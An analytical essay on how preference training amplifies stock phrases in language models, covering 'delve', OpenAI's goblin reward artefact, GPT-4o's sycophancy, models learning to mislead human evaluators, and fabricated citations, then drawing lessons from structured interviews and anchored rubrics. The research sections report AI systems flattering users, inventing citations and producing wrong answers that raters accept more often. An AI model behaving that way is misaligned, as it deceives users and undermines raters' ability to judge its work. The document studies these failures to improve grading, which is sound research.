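Juzek and Ward found large changes in word frequency between Llama Base and Llama Instruct. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent, and "firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 uses per million words. A 52.4% preference would produce a 29-fold increase if β were about 0.028, as would a 58% preference if β were about 0.1. Some combination of preference and β will fit almost any increase, so the fit is no evidence that the calculation describes what happened. The largest ratios are also the least stable. For example, Llama Base's rate for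 "nuanced", 0.6 per million, amounts to one or two uses in a collection of 2.3 million words.

The researchers also compared Llama Instruct's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that Llama Instruct used significantly more than Llama Base did, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did, so the shift isn't an artefact of Llama Base being unusually plain. Llama Instruct also favoured 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had listed as typical of chatbots.

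The cause of the shift is harder to establish. Meta had also tuned Llama Instruct to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training remains the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to produce overused words. But fine-tuning on ideal answers could do so without any rater expressing a preference. If existing models wrote some of those answers, as OpenAI says happens in its own training, a new model could copy their vocabulary. Juzek and Ward also studied only one family of models, since Meta was then the only major developer to have released both kinds. A cleaner test would change only the raters' votes.

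### How "delve" came and went

Habits of this kind can disappear. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models polish, improve or clarify texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and compared the odds that a text contained "delve" before and after. They have since extended the paper, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to newer models. For scientific abstracts, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds by about 380, GPT-4-turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. If one abstract in a thousand originally contained "delve", more than a quarter would contain it after GPT-3.5-turbo revised them. GPT-5 multiplied the odds by 0.7, so it removed the word more often than it added it.

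Yakura and colleagues write that OpenAI reacted to the attention "delve" was getting. They can't tell how from their data, because they compared finished models that differed in many ways and had no base models for comparison. OpenAI might have filtered its training data, changed its reward signals or hired different raters.

Raters' preferences alone could have caused a steep fall in the use of "delve". In Juzek and Ward's earlier experiment, people rejected abstracts that opened with the word about 58% of the time. At β = 0.1, a dislike that strong would divide the odds of such an opening by 25. We don't know whether OpenAI's raters shared it. GPT-5 has also stopped overusing most of the other signature words, which suggests a broader change than a ban on one word.

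Models may also influence raters. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later chose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The researchers didn't study raters, and naming a cup is very different from grading an answer. But people who read a model's answers all day might come to prefer its wording in a similar way, and the next round of training would then amplify a preference that the previous round had created.

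### Goblins

In a better-documented case, OpenAI's models began in 2025 to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an audit traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

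The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy instructions. As creature words became more common in training with those instructions, they rose by almost the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples of good writing, and the model becomes more inclined to use the word. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI used the standing instructions in its coding tool to tell that model not to mention goblins.

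This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two Llama models, because OpenAI examined the reward itself and compared answers to the same problem. It shows how a reward can spread a word, but not whether this reward came from human raters or how often raters' votes produce such rewards.

### Flattery and the balance of rewards

OpenAI says that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It trains its models on several signals at once, so the effect of each depends on the others. A signal that rewards flattery may do little harm while a stronger one counteracts it.

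The April 2025 update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then withdrew the update. The company promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training methods to steer the model away from flattery.

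OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it repeated the training without the clicks, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The explanation does fit a theoretical result from Shapira and colleagues, who prove that training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this tilt predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the same reasoning to biases that depend on a rater's state, but it assumes amplification and offers no separate evidence for it.

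Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeable answers to keep the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. In principle a developer could do the same for a stock phrase, but would first have to know which phrase to penalise. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, was looking for mentions of goblins in its models' answers until employees and users began to complain.

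### When wrong answers become more convincing

Training on flawed judgments could also make mistakes harder for raters to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.) They trained small models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

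The researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted how often people accepted the wrong answer:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. The models barely became more accurate. The APPS result is weak evidence about raters' scores as a training signal, because the reward there was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how their evaluators checked programs.

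The QuALITY result has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only a short excerpt, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't tell whether its answers were correct, so they could reward little except sounding convincing. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information.

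Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two QuALITY reward models, the one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues' raters did accept more wrong answers, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to what happens when a model and its reward model have the information they need.

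Both sets of results fit the amplification formula. Training can only magnify differences that the reward reflects. Neither a reward model without the passage nor a rater with no time to look anything up can give an answer much credit for being correct. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

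### Citations nobody checks

A citation can work like a stock phrase. It makes an answer look well supported, and a rater has to search for the source to check that it exists. Naboulsi (*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, 2026) put 900 questions on law, medicine and science to twelve versions of openly available models, some before and some after post-training (the fine-tuning and preference training that follow the initial training on text). Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after.

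Naboulsi also changed only the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a similarly long answer had less effect, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the result.

To see how a careless judge would score these answers, Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of the citations, without information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time. By holding the number of citations fixed, he showed that the model preferred answers with more citations. A human rater who counts references without opening them might do the same, but the 86% doesn't measure human raters.

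Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to supply citations on request may make them up when it has no real ones to supply. Testing which explanation is right would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, one of which gave no credit for a citation until someone had checked it.

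## What hiring research learned about rehearsed answers

Job applicants also learn which phrases interviewers like, from career advisers, friends and earlier interviews. They repeat these phrases to interviewers who have little time to check whether they are true. An applicant who calls herself a team player may be one, but applicants who aren't say the same thing. Psychologists who study hiring use the term "impression management" for an applicant's efforts to appear better, whether honest or not.

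Hiring is a good place to study the problem because employers eventually see how the people they hired turn out, so researchers can compare interview scores with later results. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined such comparisons for 86,311 people. People who grade AI answers seldom get to check their scores this way.

### Résumés that echo the advertisement

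US federal agencies often take applicants' descriptions of themselves on trust. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, recounts in *Trust, but Verify* that applicants once wrote long essays about their skills. From 2010 the default became a questionnaire on which they rate their own experience, from "I have no experience" to "I am an expert". According to the Niskanen Center's *Beyond the checkbox*, 90% of federal jobs rely on self-assessment.

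Applicants also get advice to use the employer's wording. Go Government's *Application questionnaires, essays and other materials* recommends using terms from the position description if they accurately reflect the applicant's experience, because many agencies screen applications by computer. St. Catherine University's *Federal Resumes and Job Applications* tells students that matching keywords improve a résumé's score in screening software. This is sensible advice for qualified applicants because it makes their relevant skills easier to find. But unqualified applicants can copy the same words, and a reader who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell who is qualified.

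According to WorkScoop, hiring managers gave up on the process when they saw that many applicants on their lists of "qualified" candidates weren't qualified. In 2019 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the US Digital Service (USDS), a federal technology team, tried a remedy at two agencies hiring IT staff. USDS's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) attributes the earlier failures to inflated self-assessments and overly general requirements. USDS didn't measure how much wording applicants copied, so the case is about unverified claims in general and only indirectly about stock phrases.

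The remedy was to have experts judge the applicants before HR staff declared anyone qualified. The experts were employees who did the same kind of work or managed people who did. They wrote the requirements, read the first two or three pages of each résumé, and interviewed by phone everyone whose résumé passed. Applicants who passed that interview had a second one. USDS's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019) gives the numbers at each stage:

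| | Health and Human Services | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 164 | 224 |
| Passed the résumé review | 103 | 78 |
| Passed the first interview | 54 | 38 |
| Passed the second interview | 36 | 25 |
| Selected by hiring managers | 7 | 13 |

In earlier hiring for similar jobs at Health and Human Services, HR staff had found 51% of applicants qualified, while the experts passed 22%. At Interior the share fell from 95% to 11%. Managers still chose more people from the shorter lists. They had selected only 3 of the 124 qualified applicants on earlier lists at Health and Human Services, and none of the 73 on Interior's single earlier list.

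At both agencies, the experts used the interviews to reject about two-thirds of the people whose résumés they had passed. USDS concludes that having experts read résumés isn't enough, because a résumé contains only what applicants report about themselves. That is reasonable, although a failed interview doesn't prove that the résumé was inflated. The interviews tested how broad and deep an applicant's knowledge was, which an honest two-page résumé might not show.

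The comparison with earlier hiring is weaker evidence. USDS didn't assign applicants at random to the old and new processes, and it changed several things at once. It rewrote the job announcements in plain language, and its administrator advertised both posts to about 500,000 Twitter followers. After filling the original vacancies, the agencies shared their lists with other offices, which gave each list more chances to produce a selection. Above all, a selection shows that a manager liked an applicant, and USDS didn't report how the new employees performed. Later totals on USDS's website are consistent with the pilot (933 of 6,450 applicants qualified and managers selected 406 of them), but they don't measure job performance either.

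A smaller test in the pilot is more relevant to grading. USDS gave two HR specialists the experts' criteria and had them review all 388 résumés. Their verdicts differed from the experts' and varied widely between the two specialists, though USDS doesn't report by how much. The written criteria evidently didn't make up for not knowing the subject. The experts also disagreed with each other at times, and a third expert had to settle 27% of résumé reviews at Health and Human Services and 20% at Interior.

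The process took HR specialists an average of 118 hours per pilot, and USDS planned for six to eight experts to give up to 50 hours each. Even so, the government has since moved in the same direction. DCPAS's *Merit Hiring Plan FAQs* (2025), guidance from the Defense Department's civilian personnel service, tells agencies to stop using self-assessments to rate and rank applicants and to include at least one technical assessment. The plan also brings back essays, as four short questions. By 2025 applicants could have a chatbot write their answers, and NIST, a federal science agency, warns its applicants that AI-generated content may get them removed from consideration.

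### When AI writes the application

In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) studied 697 applications to a charity in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Each application included six short essays, and all were from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Detection software classified 45% of the essays as AI-written, and 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay. The software seems reliable on this material, since at the same threshold it flagged none of the previous year's essays, which predate ChatGPT.

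The charity's graders had training and a rubric. For the question about what makes an excellent education, an answer earned a 3 out of 5 if it clearly defined one and showed a way to provide it. A 5 also required specific examples of what the applicant would do. Applicants never saw these criteria.

AI-written essays scored about 10% higher than the others. They were also 11% longer and 55% less likely to contain specific information, such as the applicant's university. GPT-4, which graded the same essays by the same criteria, scored the AI-written ones 13% higher. Awuah and colleagues suggest that these essays met the written criteria better because they were clear and well organised, even though their writers were not better candidates. If so, the graders applied the rubric correctly, but it gave credit for qualities that any applicant could now get from AI.

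At first the graders favoured AI-written essays about as much as GPT-4 did, but their preference roughly halved as they read more. This fits the theory in Astral Codex Ten that a showy style pleases at first and then becomes tiresome. The graders may instead have learned to recognise AI writing and marked it down on principle, though the criteria didn't tell them to.

Their suspicion doesn't seem to have helped the charity. Applicants who passed the essay stage attended a day of interviews, group work and mock teaching, where different assessors scored them afresh. Awuah and colleagues had randomly decided whose essay grades counted for each applicant, with these results:

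| Whose grades counted | Offers to applicants with wholly AI-written applications | Offers to other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 20% | 21% |
| Human graders who could see GPT-4's grades | about 16% | about 29% |
| GPT-4 | about 43% | about 37% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the researchers' estimates of the differences between groups.) GPT-4 let far more people through to the interviews, so its row shows more offers, as expected. The important comparison is within that row, where AI users whom GPT-4 let through received offers at least as often as other applicants. In the middle row, graders overruled GPT-4 most often on AI-written essays, and the applicants who submitted them did worse.

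Applicants chose whether to use AI, and only 220 applications were wholly AI-written, so these rates are imprecise. They still suggest that the graders could err either by rewarding a phrase that anyone can produce or by penalising one that good candidates may use as often as bad ones.

### How a structured interview works

In an ordinary job interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, often something different of each applicant, and forms an overall impression. A structured interview has set questions and set rules for scoring the answers. To prepare one, the employer first works out what the job requires. In the USDS pilot, the experts did this in a workshop, where they listed the tasks they performed, named the skills those tasks required and decided how much of each skill a new employee would need.

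The experts then wrote questions that would reveal those skills, and the answers they expected from a capable applicant. In some structured interviews, interviewers describe a hypothetical situation and ask what the applicant would do. In others, they ask about past behaviour, such as a time the applicant had to deal with an angry client.

The interviewer asks every applicant the same questions. In the pilot, interviewers also wrote down the answers as fully as they could, so that someone else could retrace their decisions. They then rated each answer separately as failing to meet, meeting or exceeding the requirement. HR specialists, rather than the interviewers, calculated the overall score from these ratings.

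Suppose an interviewer asks applicants what they would do if a server stopped responding during working hours. One answers, "I stay calm under pressure, communicate proactively with stakeholders and take a systematic approach." Another says they would check whether other machines on the network are down too, look at the server's logs and restart it only after saving them. An interviewer who records only an overall impression might prefer the first answer. An interviewer who scores answers against a list of the checks a competent administrator would make would fail it, because it contains none of them.

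Interviews described as structured vary a good deal. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, count as many as 18 features that can add structure, and a typical interview uses about six of them. Some interviewers rate each answer against descriptions of behaviour, while others wait until the end and use a general scale.

Structured interviews also give applicants a format to rehearse. For questions about past behaviour, interviewers commonly expect applicants to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. Job sites teach this format, so a practised storyteller can arrive with several stories that fit it. Interviewers therefore need a scoring guide that separates answers describing a good action from answers that only cover the four parts.

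### Whether interviewers agree

Two people who score the same interview agree more closely if it is structured. McDaniel and colleagues found an average correlation between their scores of 0.84 for structured interviews and 0.68 for unstructured ones. The unstructured figure is less certain because it averages 20 results, compared with 167 for structured interviews. The two averages also come from different studies, so something other than structure may explain part of the gap.

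Interviewers agree much less when each meets the applicant separately. Conway told McDaniel and colleagues of 41 results from separate interviews, in which agreement averaged 0.52, compared with an overall average of 0.81 for people watching the same interview. Together, these figures imply that about 19% of the variation in scores comes from observers disagreeing about what they saw, 29% from applicants performing differently on different occasions, and 52% from lasting differences between applicants.

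Raters who read the same AI answer are like two people watching the same interview. They can agree closely about that answer and still misjudge the model, because its next answer might be much better or worse. A grading team comparing models needs several answers from each, even if its raters agree closely.

Scoring guides don't guarantee agreement. Awuah and colleagues had two evaluators independently grade 101 of the applications in Ghana, and they gave the same grade to only 44% of the essays. This figure counts exact matches on a five-point scale, so it isn't comparable with the correlations above. GPT-4 was more consistent, matching its own earlier grade about 80% of the time, but it favoured AI-written essays more than the human evaluators did. Its grades still predicted performance on the interview day better than the evaluators' grades did, so a grader can evidently have a stronger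 bias towards a style and be more useful overall.

### Whether the scores predict job performance

Hiring researchers usually measure validity as the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. The raw correlations are modest, and much of the dispute in this field is about how far to correct them. McDaniel and colleagues made two corrections:

| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
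| Average raw correlation | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| After correcting for unreliable performance ratings | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| After also correcting for restricted range | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The first correction accounts for random error in supervisors' ratings of employees, which lowers the raw correlation. McDaniel and colleagues assumed these ratings had a reliability of 0.60 and divided the raw correlation of 0.24 by the square root of 0.60, which gave 0.31.

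The second correction deals with missing applicants. If an employer hires only people who interviewed well, researchers never see how the others would have performed. The employees' interview scores cover a narrow range, which makes any correlation look smaller. McDaniel and colleagues had evidence from only 14 cases of how much the range had shrunk, and they applied it to all their studies.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that corrections of this kind are often far too large. In many studies, researchers interview people who already work for the company and were hired by some other method. The range of those employees' interview scores has shrunk only to the extent that the other method favoured people who interview well.

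If an employer hires the top half of applicants by interview score, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.60 of its original value, and the correction would raise a small correlation by about 67%. If the employer instead hires by a test that correlates 0.50 with the interview, which is about as high as such correlations go, the standard deviation usually stays above 0.90 of its original value, and the correction should be no more than about 10%. Applying the 67% correction to studies of the second kind inflates the correlation. Sackett and colleagues found that the estimated validity of most selection methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20 once they removed corrections they considered unjustified.

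Structured interviews had the highest average validity, at 0.42. That is well below the 0.63 reported in an influential 1988 review, but almost the same as McDaniel and colleagues' 0.44. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because McDaniel and colleagues' data give only 0.31 without the correction for restricted range. The newer figure therefore can't come from removing that correction from the older one. It probably reflects stronger raw results, since the reanalysis included more recent research.

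SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, summarises the new approach as "when in doubt, don't correct". But if an employer used interview scores to choose whom to hire, leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows the right size of the correction for most of the old studies. The true average could therefore be somewhat above 0.42.

In their reply, Huffcutt and Murphy accept the average validity of structured interviews but worry about the spread. They report a validity of 0.42 ± 0.24, the widest spread among the leading methods. To express these correlations as pairwise votes, we assume that scores and performance both follow bell curves. With a validity of 0.42, the higher-scoring of two applicants is then the better worker about 64% of the time. This falls to 56% at the bottom of the range (0.18) and rises to 73% at the top (0.66). An employer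 can't tell from the average how well its own structured interview will predict performance.

Some of the spread may come from the choice of features, and some from the questions. Asked to "Tell me about a time you dealt with an angry client", one applicant might describe an ordinary day and another the best day of their career. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest asking for a time when the applicant was particularly effective, so that everyone answers the same question. They also point out that recalling an episode, choosing the best one and telling it in order can overload a nervous applicant, whose score then depends partly on memory and composure.

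### Does structure weaken impression management?

Charm should matter less when interviewers must compare each answer with an expected response and applicants can't steer the conversation. Separate ratings should also keep one impressive story from raising every score, but this isn't guaranteed, since Hosking and colleagues' raters let an overall impression affect their judgments of fact.

The higher validity of structured interviews fits this expectation but doesn't confirm it, because better agreement between interviewers would raise validity even if charm swayed them as much as before. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so the improvement in reliability from 0.68 to 0.84 would by itself raise the validity of an unstructured interview from 0.33 to about 0.37. This is still 0.07 below the 0.44 for structured interviews. Less impression management or better questions could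 explain the remaining gap.

The advantage of structured interviews isn't consistent. McDaniel and colleagues found that structured interviews predicted performance in training with a validity of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for unstructured ones. For job performance, the advantage depended on why supervisors had rated the employees. When the ratings were collected for research, structured job-related interviews had a validity of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for unstructured ones. When the ratings came from the company's own appraisals, structured job-related interviews did slightly worse, at 0.37 compared with 0.41. Several of these averages rest on few studies, but if structure worked mainly by keeping charm from swaying interviewers, we might expect it to help more consistently.

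More direct evidence shows that structure doesn't eliminate the effect of charm. Huffcutt and Murphy write that impression management is "frequent and effective" in structured interviews, even those with carefully written behavioural scales. They cite a 2002 study by Ellis and colleagues, which examined whether applicants' tactics depend on the type of structured question. A study of that design can show that the tactics persist, but researchers would need to compare the same tactics in structured and unstructured interviews to measure how much structure weakens them. Huffcutt and Murphy also note that good interview manners raise ratings beyond the effect of impression management, and that little is known about whether structure reduces this additional effect.

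Even a precise estimate of how much impression management sways interviewers would tell us only a little about stock phrases, because impression management covers everything applicants do to look better, including how they tell a story and how confident they seem. Much of the research on applicants' speech has measured features such as pitch, pace, pauses and word count. A rater reading an AI answer hears no voice, so much of what sways an interviewer is absent. The wording remains, but these studies seldom isolate its effect.

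Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, comes closer to isolating the effect of phrasing. He had a language model answer structured interview questions in standard, conversational and concise versions intended to have the same content. In the final test, which covered 216 answers, a rule requiring consistent verdicts across the three versions led the system to withhold 11 recommendations it would otherwise have made. But AI models both wrote and scored the answers. Using the same design with human interviewers would show how much of an applicant's score depends on phrasing.

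Researchers would also have to decide when phrasing should count. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine a tax accountant who is excellent at the work but seems distant in the interview, and loses to a livelier, less capable rival. For a sales job, liveliness might be a good reason to prefer the rival. The writers of a scoring guide must therefore decide that a job doesn't need charm before they can exclude it, just as graders of AI answers must decide beforehand whether warmth is part of the quality they are scoring.

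### How far the comparison holds

The most serious objection to learning from hiring is that applicants are not optimised against the interviewer. Most applicants attend a few interviews and rarely learn why they failed, whereas a model in preference training gets a reward for each of a great many answers. An interview that slightly favours charm may still serve an employer well, but training can amplify the same slight advantage until charm becomes habitual in the model's answers.

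The difference is one of degree, because applicants learn as a group. Advice that seems to work spreads through career offices and websites, and the next round of applicants follows it. Chatbots have sped this up, as the essays in Ghana show. But a model gets far more attempts than any applicant. The charity's applicants had no access to its criteria, and a model doesn't need access, since training can find what the criteria reward by trial and error.

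By the amplification formula, a modest improvement in grading can prevent a large change in the model. If raters prefer a stock phrase 55% of the time, structured grading might reduce this to 52%. (These figures are invented, since none are available from hiring research.) With a penalty β of 0.05, training would then raise the odds of the phrase about 5-fold instead of 55-fold. A phrase that started in 1% of answers would end up in about 5% of them rather than 36%. However, if the developer weakens the penalty to 0.02, the remaining 52% preference again raises the odds about 55-fold. Structured grading can therefore limit the growth, but stopping it requires removing the preference or correcting for it in the reward.

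A second objection is that a validity of 0.42 for job performance doesn't mean a structured rubric's scores would correlate 0.42 with the correctness of an AI answer, because these are different outcomes. Job performance is mostly a supervisor's opinion, and McDaniel and colleagues cite research in which two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated only 0.48. Someone who charms interviewers may also charm supervisors, so part of the 0.42 may come from charm raising both ratings.

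People who grade AI answers can sometimes check them against facts, such as the arithmetic in the pricing example, whereas employers can't look up whether an applicant will be a good administrator. When answers are checkable, a grading team can test its raters against the facts within an hour. It has no such standard for advice or fiction, and hiring research can't provide one.

A rater usually can't ask follow-up questions. In the USDS pilot, experts reading résumés let through nearly three times as many people as they finally approved, and interviews ruled out the rest. Scoring a finished AI answer is closer to reading a résumé, or to the essay grading in Ghana, than to conducting a structured interview. The graders in Ghana had training and written criteria but still gave AI-written essays higher marks. The results in both cases are less encouraging than those for structured interviews.

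The best reply to these objections is that the comparison is between raters, so applicants don't need to resemble models. In both settings, a person with limited time judges an answer shaped to please them. Hiring researchers developed methods to address that person's habits: deciding in advance what a good answer contains, scoring its parts separately, and comparing the scores with an independent outcome. A grading team can use the same steps whether an applicant or a language model produced the answer, but the size of the benefit depends on which one did, so the team has to measure the effect on its own answers and raters.

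The pilot and the essays in Ghana also suggest two starting points. Raters who can't question the author, as an interviewer would, can partly make up for it by checking the answer, for instance by running the code or redoing the sum. And when a machine can polish the text, the rubric needs to score qualities that better wording alone can't produce.

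## How to write a rubric that a stock phrase cannot satisfy

The charity's rubric in Ghana rewarded qualities that any applicant could get from a chatbot. To avoid rewarding a stock phrase, a rubric's criteria must describe something the phrase can't supply. Such criteria are hard to write from scratch because people tend to use general terms such as "thoughtful" or "well supported", qualities that stock phrases imitate.

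In 1963, the industrial psychologists Smith and Kendall proposed defining the points on a rating scale with concrete examples of behaviour instead of general terms. They had other people check that the examples were clear. Psychologists call the result a behaviourally anchored rating scale.

### Building a scale from real answers

Writing a rubric starts with a sentence that states the target quality. A team that grades business advice might write, "The answer leaves the owner better able to make this decision." The sentence is useful if it lets a rater recognise a fluent answer that fails, which "The answer is insightful and professional" would not do.

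Next, the team collects real answers of varied quality. Job researchers usually collect critical incidents, which are short accounts of something a worker did especially well or badly. In *Development of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Klieger, Kell and colleagues gathered about 430 of them from managers, for jobs that require moderate training. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) call such scales time-consuming and expensive to build, and tried a cheaper source. They asked 68 people online 12 interview questions about social skills and found the replies good enough to make scales from.

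People who grade AI answers can get examples more easily, because a model will produce as many as they want. But they need to include fluent answers that are wrong and clumsy answers that are right. If every correct example is also well written, raters can't tell which quality earns the marks.

The team then splits the target quality into dimensions by asking what makes the good answers good and the bad ones bad. Klieger and colleagues took their seven dimensions mainly from earlier research. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, to find the components of engineers' performance. A dimension is worth keeping if some of the collected answers do well on it and badly on the others.

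The anchors come from the same collection. Each describes what an answer at that level does, such as "works out how many extra sales would cover the price cut". An anchor like "shows strong commercial awareness" describes an impression, which a stock phrase can also create.

Finally, people who didn't write the anchors test them by sorting them back into dimensions, working from an unlabeled list in random order. Smith and Kendall called this retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back into the original language. If one person files "considers the wider context" under relevance and another under depth, the team rewrites or drops the anchor.

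Retranslation tests only whether an anchor is clear. Even if every sorter filed "mentions that results may vary" under uncertainty, the anchor would still reward a stock phrase. Smith and Kendall were not trying to solve that problem, so a team grading AI answers has to add its own check.

### Whether anchors improve scores

Anchors seem to help interviewers somewhat. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) reports a meta-analysis by Taylor and Small of 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour. Interviews scored with anchored scales had an average validity (correlation with job performance) of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the others. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two applicants is the better worker about 61% of the time with anchors and 58% without.

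Better agreement between interviewers explains little of that gain. Reliability was 0.77 with anchors and 0.73 without, a difference that would by itself raise validity from 0.26 to about 0.27. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors also keep interviewers' attention on behaviour that matters for the job. But the meta-analysis compares different studies, and employers who write anchors may also write better questions.

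Their review also covers a study by Maurer, who found that anchored scales made ratings more accurate, and that people who knew the job rated no better than people who didn't when both groups used them. In another study they reviewed, Reilly and colleagues found that an applicant's disability biased ratings less when all five points on the scale had anchors than when only the top and bottom points did or when none did. Levashina and colleagues still call rating scales "surprisingly underresearched". They found only four new articles on the subject after an earlier review had attributed the popularity of anchors to their logical appeal rather than to strong evidence.

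Research on how supervisors rate their staff was more discouraging. As *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* recounts, Landy and Farr reviewed many rating formats in 1980, found no clear evidence that any was better than the rest, and called for a moratorium on research into rating formats. According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), researchers had begun to shift their attention away from the properties of scales in the late 1970s.

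An experiment in that tradition, *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, suggests a possible reason. Thirty graduate students rated three professors on Smith and Kendall's type of scale, on the same dimensions without anchors, and on dimensions the researchers had chosen in advance. Ratings in all three formats were too generous and showed a halo effect, but the dimensions derived by Smith and Kendall's method did somewhat better than the ones chosen in advance. With only three professors this is slight evidence, but part of the benefit may come from working out the dimensions properly, whether or not anchors appear on the form.

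In a set of slides, Gorman (2021) argues that the case against rating formats relied on a poor measure. Researchers had counted rating "errors" such as generosity and halo, which don't reliably show whether ratings are accurate. For example, a supervisor whose staff are all good should give everyone high marks. Landy, who had called for the moratorium on format research, declared it over in 2009.

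Supervisors rate months of work they only partly remember, while interviewers score an answer just after hearing it. Rating an AI answer on a screen is more like scoring an interview, so the interview studies are the better guide, and they suggest a modest gain. None of this research added stock phrases to answers, so it can't show whether anchors make raters less susceptible to such phrases.

### A rubric for judging arguments

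Stock phrases can sway raters most when nobody can look up the right answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for such questions, which include much of ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. The rubric is based on the premise that people can judge an argument more easily than a conclusion. For example, philosophers who may never agree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is irrelevant to a utilitarian who discusses only finite cases.

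The dataset consists of short texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts. Six people gave 1,458 ratings to 951 critiques, about half of which language models had written. One rating took 5 to 15 minutes on average when both texts were short. Every score runs from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
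| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument (lower is better) |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point (a description, not a mark of quality) |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from strength × centrality |

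Cooper and colleagues fix the meaning of most scores with descriptions and examples, though their scale is not behaviourally anchored in Smith and Kendall's sense, since they don't report having other people sort the anchors. Many of the examples rule out a familiar kind of empty sentence. Their example of dead weight is a critique that says the position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" without explaining which complexities and why they matter. A bare complaint that the position doesn't justify its claims gets zero for strength. So does the remark that a policy could have other downsides, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that.

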